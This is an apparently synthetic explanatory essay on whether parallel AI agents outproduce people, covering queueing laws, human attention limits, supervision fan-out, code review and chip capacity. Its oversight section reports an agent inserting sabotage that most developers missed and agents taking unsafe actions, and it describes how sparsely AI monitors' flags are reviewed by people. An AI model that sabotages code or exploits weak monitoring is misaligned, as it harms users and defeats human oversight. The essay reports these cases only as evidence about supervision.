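# Whether working in parallel gives AI systems a decisive productivity advantage over people

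## What does it mean for AI systems to work in parallel?

AI systems work in parallel when many copies of a model run at the same time, each on its own job or on part of a shared one. A company that has trained a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) can start one copy or ten thousand, if it has enough chips. A person can attend closely to only a few tasks at once. Some forecasts of very rapid technological change build on this contrast. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, for example, considers an imaginary company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times faster than a human.

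The size of the advantage depends on three quantities that people often confuse: how many copies are running, how much useful work they finish, and how much faster the world changes as a result. Ten times as many copies may finish only three times as much work, and that extra work may not bring a new medicine or a better computer chip any sooner if something else is causing the delay.

### Agents, tokens and speed

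A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. The cycle repeats until the model reaches its goal or hits a stopping condition. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, uses the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives nearly the same description.

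Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because another agent may set it. An agent started by another agent is called a subagent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as a separate copy of the model with its own context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. A subagent might read forty files to find one function, but it returns only the answer. Subagents make it harder to count agents, because a programmer who starts one agent may have a dozen running a minute later.

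Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. According to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Providers commonly charge by the token, including for the hidden reasoning that a model writes before its visible answer, so a one-line reply can be expensive. The number of tokens an agent uses is a poor guide to what it achieves.

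Concurrency is the number of agents or tasks running at the same time. Throughput is the number of tasks finished per unit of time. Serial speed is how fast one agent completes steps that must follow one another. Two agents can match one agent with twice the serial speed on many small, unrelated tasks. But on a long proof in which every line depends on the one before, a second agent helps very little, while doubling one agent's serial speed halves the time.

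### Separate tasks, divided tasks and repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many agents is to give each one a separate task. In *New trend*, the software newsletter writer Gergely describes engineers who start several coding agents at once, each on a different problem. The agents don't need to communicate, and their work comes together only when a person checks it. Willison, whom the newsletter quotes, had doubted the practice because he could barely keep up with reviewing one agent's output. He changed his mind when he noticed how many tasks, such as research and maintenance, he could hand off without much thought, though he still reviews only one significant change at a time.

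Dividing one task among several agents is harder. In the simple version, which Anthropic calls "sectioning", the parts are independent and run side by side. In a more flexible version, one agent works out the parts as it goes, assigns them to others and combines the results. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a guide to its coding product Claude Code, describes a command that splits a large change to a program among 5 to 30 subagents. Each subagent works in its own copy of the files, so that agents don't overwrite one another's work, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the shared code. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) contrasts coding with Anthropic's research assistant, whose subagents search for different things without changing a shared workspace. Coordination overhead is the time and tokens that agents use to divide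 work, exchange messages, wait and resolve conflicts.

Agents can also make many attempts at the same task, which Anthropic calls "voting". Several copies work on one problem, and a majority vote, an automatic test or another model selects the result. Epoch AI's example is Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same question. Repeated attempts can make an answer more reliable, or solve a problem that a single try would probably miss, but they don't multiply output. Twenty agents attempting the same proof produce at most one proof, so a twentyfold increase in concurrency can leave throughput unchanged.

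Real systems often combine these kinds of parallel work. A single job in Claude Code can split an audit of a large program among many subagents, then have others cross-check the findings. If a company "runs a thousand agents," readers would need to know the mix of work those agents do before drawing conclusions about output.

### From concurrency to throughput: Little's law

A theorem from the mathematics of queues ties concurrency to throughput. In its general form, which Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, restates, the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive times the average time each one spends there. Over a period in which agents finish every task that they start, arrivals and completions are equal, which gives

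concurrency = completion rate × average task time.

Suppose eight agents are always busy and each agent takes 40 minutes, or two-thirds of an hour, on average to finish a task. Together they finish 8 ÷ 2/3 = 12 tasks an hour.

The proof starts from the total time the eight agents work in an eight-hour day, which is 8 × 480 = 3,840 agent-minutes. Dividing that total by the 480 minutes in the day gives the average number of tasks in progress, 8. Dividing it by the 96 tasks finished gives the average time per task, 40 minutes. Both averages come from the same total, so they cannot vary independently. The law holds regardless of the order in which agents take up tasks, even when work arrives in bursts.

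Little's law relates three averages after the fact. As Little puts it, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business." The law does not imply that 16 agents will finish 24 tasks an hour. If the eight new agents compete for the same test machine, or wait for the same person to answer their questions, the average task may take 80 minutes, and 16 agents will then finish 12 an hour, the same as 8 did. The formula also does not account for quality. If a third of those 12 results are wrong, only 8 are usable, and people have to spend time finding out which ones to discard.

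### How far division can speed up one job: Amdahl's law

Throughput matters most to someone with a long list of tasks, but someone with one large job cares about when it will be done. The classic result on how much parallel work can speed up a single job comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against colleagues who favored machines with many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, which seemed to be inherently sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it by two-thirds. The whole job could therefore run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest.

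His paper contained no equation. The formula that now carries his name is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N),

where p is the fraction of the job that can be divided and N is the number of processors or, here, agents. Take a job that would occupy one agent for ten hours, of which nine hours can be divided and one cannot. With 100 agents the nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes. The remaining hour is still an hour. The job takes 65.4 minutes in all, about 9 times faster than before. Since nothing shortens that last hour, no number of agents can make the job more than 10 times faster. Returns fall off early, too: 10 agents already give a speedup of 5.3, and another 990 raise it only to 9.9. Doubling the serial speed of every agent, by contrast, halves the total time at any team size.

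Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the formula fits language models. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on others. They assigned the tasks in advance to minimize coordination. As the formula predicts, extra agents helped most when eighteen of the twenty tasks were independent and hardly at all when sixteen were interdependent. Even the highly parallel sets fell short of the theoretical bound overall, with a speedup of about 2.2, although teams of one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not fall significantly below it. The bound held in these tests, but small tasks shared by at most five agents are weak evidence about how five hundred agents would perform on a real problem.

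*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for the shortfall by multiplying N by a coordination efficiency E between 0 and 1. At an efficiency of one half, 100 agents contribute as much as 50 perfectly coordinated ones, and the speedup in the ten-hour example drops from 9.2 to 8.5. This correction is mild because a constant E leaves the ceiling of 10 in place. If overhead grows as the team grows, extra agents can make the job slower. Mieczkowski and colleagues open their paper with Frederick Brooks's similar remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

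*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) is the best-known reply to Amdahl. It reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs whose serial share was 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow them no more than about 200. The speedups were higher because Gustafson's team had enlarged the problems along with the machine. He pointed out that engineers with a bigger computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, rather than the old one faster. Agents could likewise take on a bigger job. If 100 of them work for ten hours, with one hour serial and all of them busy for the other nine, they do work that would take one agent 901 hours. That is a gain of about 90 times, compared with about 9 on the fixed job, which had the same serial hour and the same number of agents.

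The benefit of working in parallel therefore depends heavily on whether there is more divisible work worth doing. A company with 50,000 old files to convert fits Gustafson's case, while a mathematician who needs one particular proof is closer to Amdahl's. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies this distinction to people who direct agents. In Liang's model, the serial fraction is the share of decisions that only a human can make, because the agent cannot infer what the person wants. More agents let people take on more routine work, but work that is mostly new hardly speeds up. Liang acknowledges that this result follows partly from the assumption that a constant share of decisions needs a human, a share that an agent could shrink by learning on the job.

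### Adding one more worker

Human organizations have long done many things at once, so comparing one person with a thousand agents is mostly beside the point. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, puts Google at 200,000 employees and 30,000 middle managers. According to IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers, and it uses software to hire, evaluate and pay the drivers. Human organizations also face the same limit as agents. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, a hundred engineers cannot finish it more than ten times faster than one.

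A fair comparison between AI systems and people considers what it costs to add one more worker, how long that takes, and how much coordination the new worker requires. Adding a person clearly takes longer. A firm that wants another experienced engineer has to find, persuade and train one, who then needs time to learn how the firm does things. Another copy of a model needs only computing power. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats this as a source of growth that human labor lacks, since a developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies.

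Dwarkesh goes further and imagines firms that copy their best engineer a million times, with skills, judgment and unwritten knowledge intact. He is describing future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and he gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. A modest version already exists in Claude Code, where an agent can "fork" a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far, a more complete memory of the work than a manager could give a new colleague.

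Copying an AI system avoids the delay of hiring, but it has drawbacks. Anthropic warns that running several sessions at once multiplies token use, so copies are quick to start but not free to run. Copies also still need to coordinate. Even two with identical context begin to differ as soon as they start work, and anything one learns afterwards must reach the other through a message or a shared file. Copies that share their training and context are also likely to share their mistakes. In research that Mieczkowski and colleagues review, the gains from extra agents depend strongly on how much the agents differ.

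### What would count as decisive

The advantage counts as decisive here if it meets two conditions. Agents must deliver more finished, usable work than an employer could get by hiring people at a comparable cost, and that work must speed up real outcomes. A software firm whose agents produce as much as five extra programmers would, at the same cost, gains convenience but fails the first condition. A drug company whose agents design candidates a hundred times faster may meet the first condition but fail the second, since, as Liang notes, clinical trials take years no matter how quickly someone designs the drug.

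Most published numbers describe something short of either condition. They fall on a ladder, with the easiest things to count at the bottom.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without more progress |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Agent-workdays: blocks of eight hours in which an agent runs, whatever it achieves | Agents wait for slow tools or repeat failed steps |
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Many agents attempt one problem or read the same files |
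| Code and experiments | Lines of code, proposed changes, test runs | Reviewers reject the code, or the experiments settle nothing |
| Finished, usable work | Merged changes (code that a project accepts into its shared code base) and other results that people put to use | Something else was holding the project up |
| Progress | Better models, medicines or products, and how soon they arrive | This is the outcome itself |

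AI agents' running time and output can be poor guides to how much research gets done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, and cautions that it does not amount to three days of research. OpenAI says that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. It also notes that its researchers were running more experiments in a period when its computing power had grown too, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

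OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these counts, for a reason much like Amdahl's. As agents take over the tasks they can do, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and come to limit how fast the work advances.

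## How many agents can one person direct and check?

Developers who watch their coding agents closely mostly run two to four at a time. Some teams report running dozens per engineer by planning more at the start and leaving much of the checking to software. The numbers differ because each task takes less human attention when people work this second way. Psychologists have measured limits on attention since the 1930s, and robotics researchers later worked out a formula for how many machines one operator can handle.

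### Doing two things at once

In a standard experiment, a person responds as fast as possible to two signals, for instance by pressing a key when a tone sounds and then naming a letter on a screen. When the gap between the signals is long, both responses are quick. As the experimenter shortens the gap, the first response often stays quick but the second slows down. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, credits Telford with first demonstrating this delay, in 1931, and with naming it the "psychological refractory period". At short gaps, cutting the gap by another 100 milliseconds often adds about 100 milliseconds to the second response time, so presenting the second signal sooner does not produce an earlier response. Pashler compares this to entering a bank right behind another customer when only one teller is on duty.

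The delay occurs even though the tasks in these experiments are easy. It also appears when one response uses the hand and the other the eyes, or one the voice and the other a foot, so competition between the hands does not explain it. In tasks that involve a choice, the delay persists when the gap between signals is the same on every trial, which rules out surprise as the cause, and it nearly disappears when the first signal needs no response. Pashler concludes that people choose actions one at a time and probably retrieve memories one at a time too, while other steps can overlap. Researchers still disagree about why. According to *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*, a prominent account treats the bottleneck as a fixed part of the mind, while others treat it as a strategy of taking tasks in turn.

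A person directing agents rarely has to respond to two of them within a second. More often, the person switches from one task to another, which psychologists study in separate experiments. In a design by Rogers and Monsell, described in *Multitasking*, participants might judge the size of a digit on two trials, then whether it is odd or even on the next two, and so on. The switch cost is the extra time people need on a trial where the task changes, compared with one where it repeats. This extra time is small. In earlier work summarized in *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?*, it was 78 milliseconds when participants had 350 milliseconds to prepare and 53 milliseconds when they had 1,250. *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization* found a larger average switch cost, 168 milliseconds, for switches between two kinds of categorization.

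Interruptions are closer to what happens when an agent stops to ask a question. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, 42 participants worked through a task with several subtasks and were interrupted before the second, third or fourth. They took 485 to 639 milliseconds longer on the next subtask than they did without an interruption. The delay was longest when the interruption came before the third subtask, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52 and 0.41 against the other two positions).

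Errors are a more serious problem than delay. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* tested 65 people on a procedure with a fixed order of steps. They made order mistakes 22.3% of the time after long interruptions and 6.8% after short ones, a very large effect (partial eta squared 0.64). According to the review of earlier studies in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, people also often forget to return to the interrupted task at all.

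A developer who switched between agents twenty times an hour would lose only about ten seconds to half-second delays. These laboratory times are a poor estimate of the time supervision takes, because participants had to recall only a simple rule, whereas a developer has to recall what an agent was building and why. The more useful findings for supervision are that one decision can delay another and that people make more mistakes when they return to a task after a long absence.

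### Fan-out: one operator, several robots

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can keep usefully busy. A robot works for a while after each instruction, which is its neglect time. The operator then needs some interaction time to understand the robot's situation and give it another instruction. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula that amounts to

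fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

While one robot runs alone, which is its neglect time, the operator can attend to as many others as fit into that time. The 1 in the formula counts the first robot. A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver's fan-out is 1. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) also used tolerance for neglect to calculate how much free time an operator has for other robots.

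In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a close variant of the formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. They gave each of eight people 18 robots, more than they thought anyone could use, and measured the average number moving. They ran the trials as races with cash prizes because some earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard. There were three types of robot, which had the same controls but handled obstacles differently.

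| Robot type | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Detects nearby obstacles and plans a way around them | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Estimated effort per instruction did not differ significantly between the robot types. Fan-out rose because the better robots kept going longer on their own, especially in the easier maze. When the researchers lowered the screen resolution, so that people had to scroll, effort rose by 25% to 46% and fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

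Making the robots faster reduced fan-out. At five times the speed, the average number of bouncing robots in motion fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because each one ran into trouble sooner. Yet 1.62 robots at that speed cover about 1.8 times as much ground as 4.44 slow ones. With faster AI models, an engineer might likewise manage fewer agents at once and still get more done.

The formula assumes that the operator responds as soon as a machine needs attention. In practice, a machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, corrected for this by adding the waiting time to the interaction time:

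fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In a simulation of identical drones with independent tasks, the correction cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from loss of situation awareness, when the operator no longer knew what was going on. This kind of waiting cut capacity by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. In another simulation, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

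### From robots to coding agents

Suppose a coding agent works unattended for 30 minutes and then needs six minutes of an engineer's attention. One engineer can direct 30/6 + 1 = 6 such agents. If better models let each agent work for two hours between interactions and it still needed six minutes of attention, one engineer could direct 120/6 + 1 = 21.

However, the engineer is equally busy in both cases, with ten six-minute interactions an hour. If each interaction finishes a task, then by Little's law six agents on a 36-minute cycle and 21 agents on a 126-minute cycle both finish ten tasks an hour. The larger group achieves more only because each task is bigger, and bigger tasks usually take longer to check. If two hours of an agent's work takes 24 minutes to check, fan-out falls back to six. Greater autonomy therefore raises fan-out only when the attention each task needs grows more slowly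 than the time an agent can work alone.

Waiting reduces fan-out further. If each half-hour agent sits unnoticed for four minutes on average, fan-out drops from 6 to 30/10 + 1 = 4. Averages also leave out the effect of unequal tasks. Six agents with staggered finishing times keep one person steadily busy, but if all six finish together, the last one waits half an hour.

Coding agents have existed for only a few years, and there is little research on how people supervise them. Most of the work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). For *ParallelPilot* (2026), one of the more detailed recent studies of parallel agents, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people from their own research organization at Microsoft, all regular users of parallel coding agents. Eight said they usually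 ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. Each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, although one person also described handing 20 small, separate issues to agents in the cloud.

All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. One returned to the first window and could not remember what they had told the agent there to do. Another would come back to a session and find it stuck. A third found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one at a time would have.

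Olsen and Wood had anticipated some of these problems. They include in interaction time the time spent deciding which machine needs attention and recalling what it was doing, and both should take longer as the number of machines grows. The interaction time in the formula is therefore not fixed, because each extra agent adds slightly to the time needed to supervise each of the others.

An agent takes some of a person's attention even while it works on its own. Participants in the user study *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) kept part of their attention on a running agent because it might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment. Those who turned to other work had to monitor both that work and the agent.

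Better tools can raise the limit somewhat. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and signals when an agent needs help. In a test, 16 developers each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes to complete a similar set without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the number of tasks finished per minute rose by 63%. Fourteen developers completed all six tasks with the dashboard, compared with eight without it.

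They did not, however, report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The experiment also left out much of the usual supervision work, since nobody had to review or merge the code. Nearly all the participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, so experienced users might gain less from the dashboard.

The formula also omits fatigue, counting a minute of attention at the end of the day the same as one in the morning. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani says he might run three agents in a two-hour session, each on a task whose result he can review in 30 minutes. The formula gives a limit of four agents if he has to finish the reviews within the two hours, or five if he does them afterwards. His actual limit is three or four, depending on how complex the work is.

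Osmani attributes much of the strain to worry about what an agent may be getting wrong while he is looking elsewhere. He describes adding a third agent, then a fourth, and by noon accepting output without careful review while still feeling productive. In his experience, he gets more usable code from three agents he reviews properly than from six he half supervises. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who said he can start four agents in parallel and be worn out for the day by 11 a.m. These are personal impressions, but they fit the numbers from the Microsoft interviews.

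### When finished work waits for review

The fan-out formula assumes that an agent sits idle until a person attends to it, but an agent can start its next task while the finished one waits for review. In the earlier example, eight agents need 40 minutes per task and finish 12 tasks an hour. If a person needs ten minutes to review each result, they can review six an hour, so the backlog grows by six every hour. After an eight-hour day, 48 results are waiting, which would take another full day to review.

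Making the agents wait removes the backlog, but the person's reviewing still limits output. The eight agents together finish six tasks an hour. On average, four are working, one is under review and three are waiting. Five agents could finish as many, which is the fan-out the formula gives for these times (40/10 + 1).

Delays become long well before the reviewer is fully occupied. The simplest model of a queue assumes that tasks arrive at random and review times vary at random. In that model, a reviewer who can handle six tasks an hour takes an average of one hour to return a result when five tasks arrive per hour, and two hours when 5.5 arrive. A team that wants quick reviews has to leave its reviewers some idle time.

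In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani explains that when people wrote the code, reviews kept pace without anyone planning for it because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. But Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent produces 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person can't keep up with even one agent while it is writing.

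Willison reviews only one significant change at a time and gives his other agents work that needs little checking, such as a prototype whose code he does not plan to keep. For code he does intend to keep, he writes a detailed specification first, as he explains in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025). Checking whether code follows a plan he has already chosen is much easier than working out what unfamiliar code is for and whether the project needs it. But writing the specification also takes effort, so the total saving is smaller than the saving in review.

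A company can also limit each reviewer's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum above which the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If the company does none of these, reviewers may read less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites people's reports that they find it hard to stay engaged while overseeing agents.

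Long and colleagues describe an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers working with coding agents failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. When a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Minimal review was the most common cause. A person's final approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone found out whether the code was sound. The same doubt applies to the payments company Stripe, where people check the more than 1,300 pull requests that agents produce each week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how thorough the reviews are or whether they ever change the outcome.

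### Checking less than everything

People do not have to check every task. If a person can review six tasks an hour and one task in four needs review, the agents can finish 24 an hour without creating a backlog. If only one in twenty needs review, they can finish 120, but 114 of them go unreviewed. If 1% of those 114 contain a serious mistake that the automatic checks miss, roughly one such mistake gets through every hour. Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake and how hard it is to undo.

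The most basic automatic check is a software test, which runs the new code and compares the result with the expected one. Tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. In automated review, another agent reads the change and sends it back if it finds a problem. This can uncover faults that nobody anticipated, but a reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may overlook the same faults.

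With batched approval, a person still reviews the changes, but does several in one sitting. If recalling the background takes four minutes of a ten-minute review, reviewing five related changes together takes 34 minutes instead of 50. Teams can also sort changes by risk. Osmani bases the amount of review on what would happen if the code broke, how long it will be in use and how many people need to understand it.

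The team behind Kiro, an AI coding product from Amazon's cloud division AWS, uses several of these methods. Kathy Kam, who leads its engineering, said in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that a single engineer might have as many as 50 agents running at once. If each agent ran for half an hour and then needed the engineer, the engineer could give it about 37 seconds. But some agents plan or write code while others review it, fix it or open pull requests, so the engineer has fewer than 50 separate tasks to check.

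Kam's engineers spend much of their time dividing the work and writing shared conventions, so that each agent can run with as few interruptions as possible. Without that planning, she says, an agent produces something "locally optimal" that is "not great for everyone else". This failure is hard to catch by checking tasks one at a time, because each change can look fine by itself.

The team also takes more care with decisions that are harder to reverse. It builds optional add-ons quickly because they are easy to withdraw, but is more careful about how Kiro stores memory, which would be hard to change once customers rely on it. To judge results, Doerrfeld recommends counting how often teams have to undo changes or repeat instructions, since people can easily inflate the number of pull requests.

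OpenAI's advertising team went further. At QCon San Francisco in November 2026, Brian Yang described building ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and no human-written code. According to his conference abstract, agents did the work, verified it and retried when it failed. People controlled the product's purpose, architecture and constraints, and decided when to release it. According to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), the team relied on several layers of tests, batched pull request reviews and sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent's mistakes cannot affect real systems.

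The product reached more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. That shows the agents helped build something that worked, but the revenue probably came more from ChatGPT's huge audience than from how the team wrote its code. Yang also reported "slop" (careless, low-quality code) and unsafe actions by agents. Code review can catch slop before it reaches customers, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, so sandboxes matter even for a team with excellent reviewers.

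Yang's main example, making a slow part of the product respond faster, is unusually easy to check automatically. The agents can measure the speed before and after each change and run tests to check that nothing else broke. There is no such measurement for deciding which feature to build.

In *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo describes how another OpenAI team made human review optional. Three engineers used Codex to build an internal software product over five months, merging about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until those agents approved it.

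As the agents produced more code, human testing became the bottleneck, so the engineers enabled Codex to test the product. An agent could start its own copy of the product, use it through a web browser and read its performance records. Later, agents could also reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video showing that the fix worked.

Quality was harder to automate. Codex copied patterns that were already in the code, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The engineers then wrote their standards down as mechanical rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

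Lopopolo defends merging code with few checks when agents produce far more than people can read, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. His argument is convincing for an internal product with hundreds of users, where someone can repair a mistake the next morning, but much weaker for software that moves money or controls medical equipment. He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

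OpenAI says that by December 2025 Codex was reviewing every internal pull request. 龙 reports in *Codex主管Tibo* that Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, has said an automatic security check now covers every pull request and blocks any change it flags. Sottiaux considers the company's review models better than people at finding errors, and wants people to concentrate on what the software is for and whether it is worth building.

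People also see very little of how agents do their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At these ratios, oversight depends almost entirely on the automatic filter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing human reviewers by planting known errors in work awaiting their approval and measuring how many they catch. A company could test its automatic filter the same way, which would give it some basis for deciding how many agents to run without a person watching.

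## How many agents can the available computing power run?

If software does most of the checking, a company can run far more agents than its staff could supervise, and computing power becomes the limit. With a large open model, one of NVIDIA's recent AI chips can run roughly 50 coding agents at once, each writing about 30 tokens a second. Short conversations can triple the number of agents, and very long ones can cut it to a tenth. Making each agent write faster reduces the number even more steeply.

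### How one set of chips serves many agents

A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion of them, which take up 500 gigabytes in a compact format. To write each token, the chips move weights from memory into their calculating units and compute the token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the timing for a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. That pass can serve a hundred agents almost as quickly as one, because the chips load the weights once and compute the next token in every conversation. Conversations that share a pass form a batch.

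Each conversation also needs its own memory. The chips keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In Kimi K2.6, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation is about 280 megabytes, and the chips read all of it each time they add a token.

Suppose B agents each send an 8,000-token prompt and get 1,000 tokens back. The memory reads take about

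868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The 868 milliseconds is the time needed to read the weights 1,000 times, and reading each agent's cache adds half a millisecond. The chips also need about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation per agent, mostly to process the prompt. Calculation and memory reads can overlap, so whichever takes longer determines the total time.

| Agents in the batch | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, whole rack |
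|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 13 seconds | 77 | 667,000 |

Going from one agent to 100 multiplies the rack's output by nearly 100 and slows each agent by only about 5%. Above roughly 870 agents, calculation takes longer than the memory reads, so total output stops rising. Beyond that point, running ten times as many agents cuts each one's speed to a tenth.

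Real racks fall well short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that systems reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. But most providers probably speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. With both adjustments, the estimate for the rack is about 400,000 tokens a second.

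The turning point in the table is a general feature of serving models. For the simplest case, a single chip and short conversations, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the formula

time per token = the larger of (size of weights / memory speed) and (2 × number of weights × batch size / calculating speed).

The best batch size makes the two terms equal. A smaller batch raises the cost per token without delivering tokens any sooner, and a larger one slows every agent without lowering that cost.

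### From tokens to agents

The number of agents follows from a division:

number of agents = total tokens per second / tokens per second per agent.

Leading commercial models delivered roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second in spring 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no fewer than 35. At that speed, a rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second can run about 11,400 agents, or 159 per chip. Their caches would fit in the rack's memory, filling about 3.2 of its 13.4 terabytes. This calculation assumes that the rack is always full, that the agents never pause and that every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

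Coding agents usually need much more input than that. About 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks, with 3.5 million chips, had been sold by the end of 2025. The next table divides Epoch AI's estimates of their combined token throughput by the same 35 tokens a second.

| Input and output per request | Total output tokens per second | Agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 165 |
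| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The last row is probably too low for agents, because the model behind it assumes that the chips process every prompt from scratch. A real agent usually adds a little text to a conversation that the chips have already processed. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes 393 recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, in which the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. If the results of the earlier processing are still cached in memory, the chips can skip nearly all of that input.

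Memory then becomes the constraint. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed these sessions on two eight-chip servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion weights. The newer server, with B300 chips, handled 384 agents whose caches held about 43 million tokens. The older one, with B200 chips, had room for about 22 million tokens, which was already too little for 196 agents. It found only 73% of the input in its fast memory and had to fetch nearly 20% from slower memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but the weights take up the same space on both, so the newer server has nearly twice as much left for conversations.

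A second benchmark measures agents per chip directly. The test, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), replays coding sessions and adds agents until the system misses its speed target. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and an average input of 27,000 tokens, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, or about 4,100 per rack. An H200, from the previous generation, ran 1.4 agents. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system and Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so the results may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the chips. NVIDIA gives the test's speed target as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis gives it as 20.

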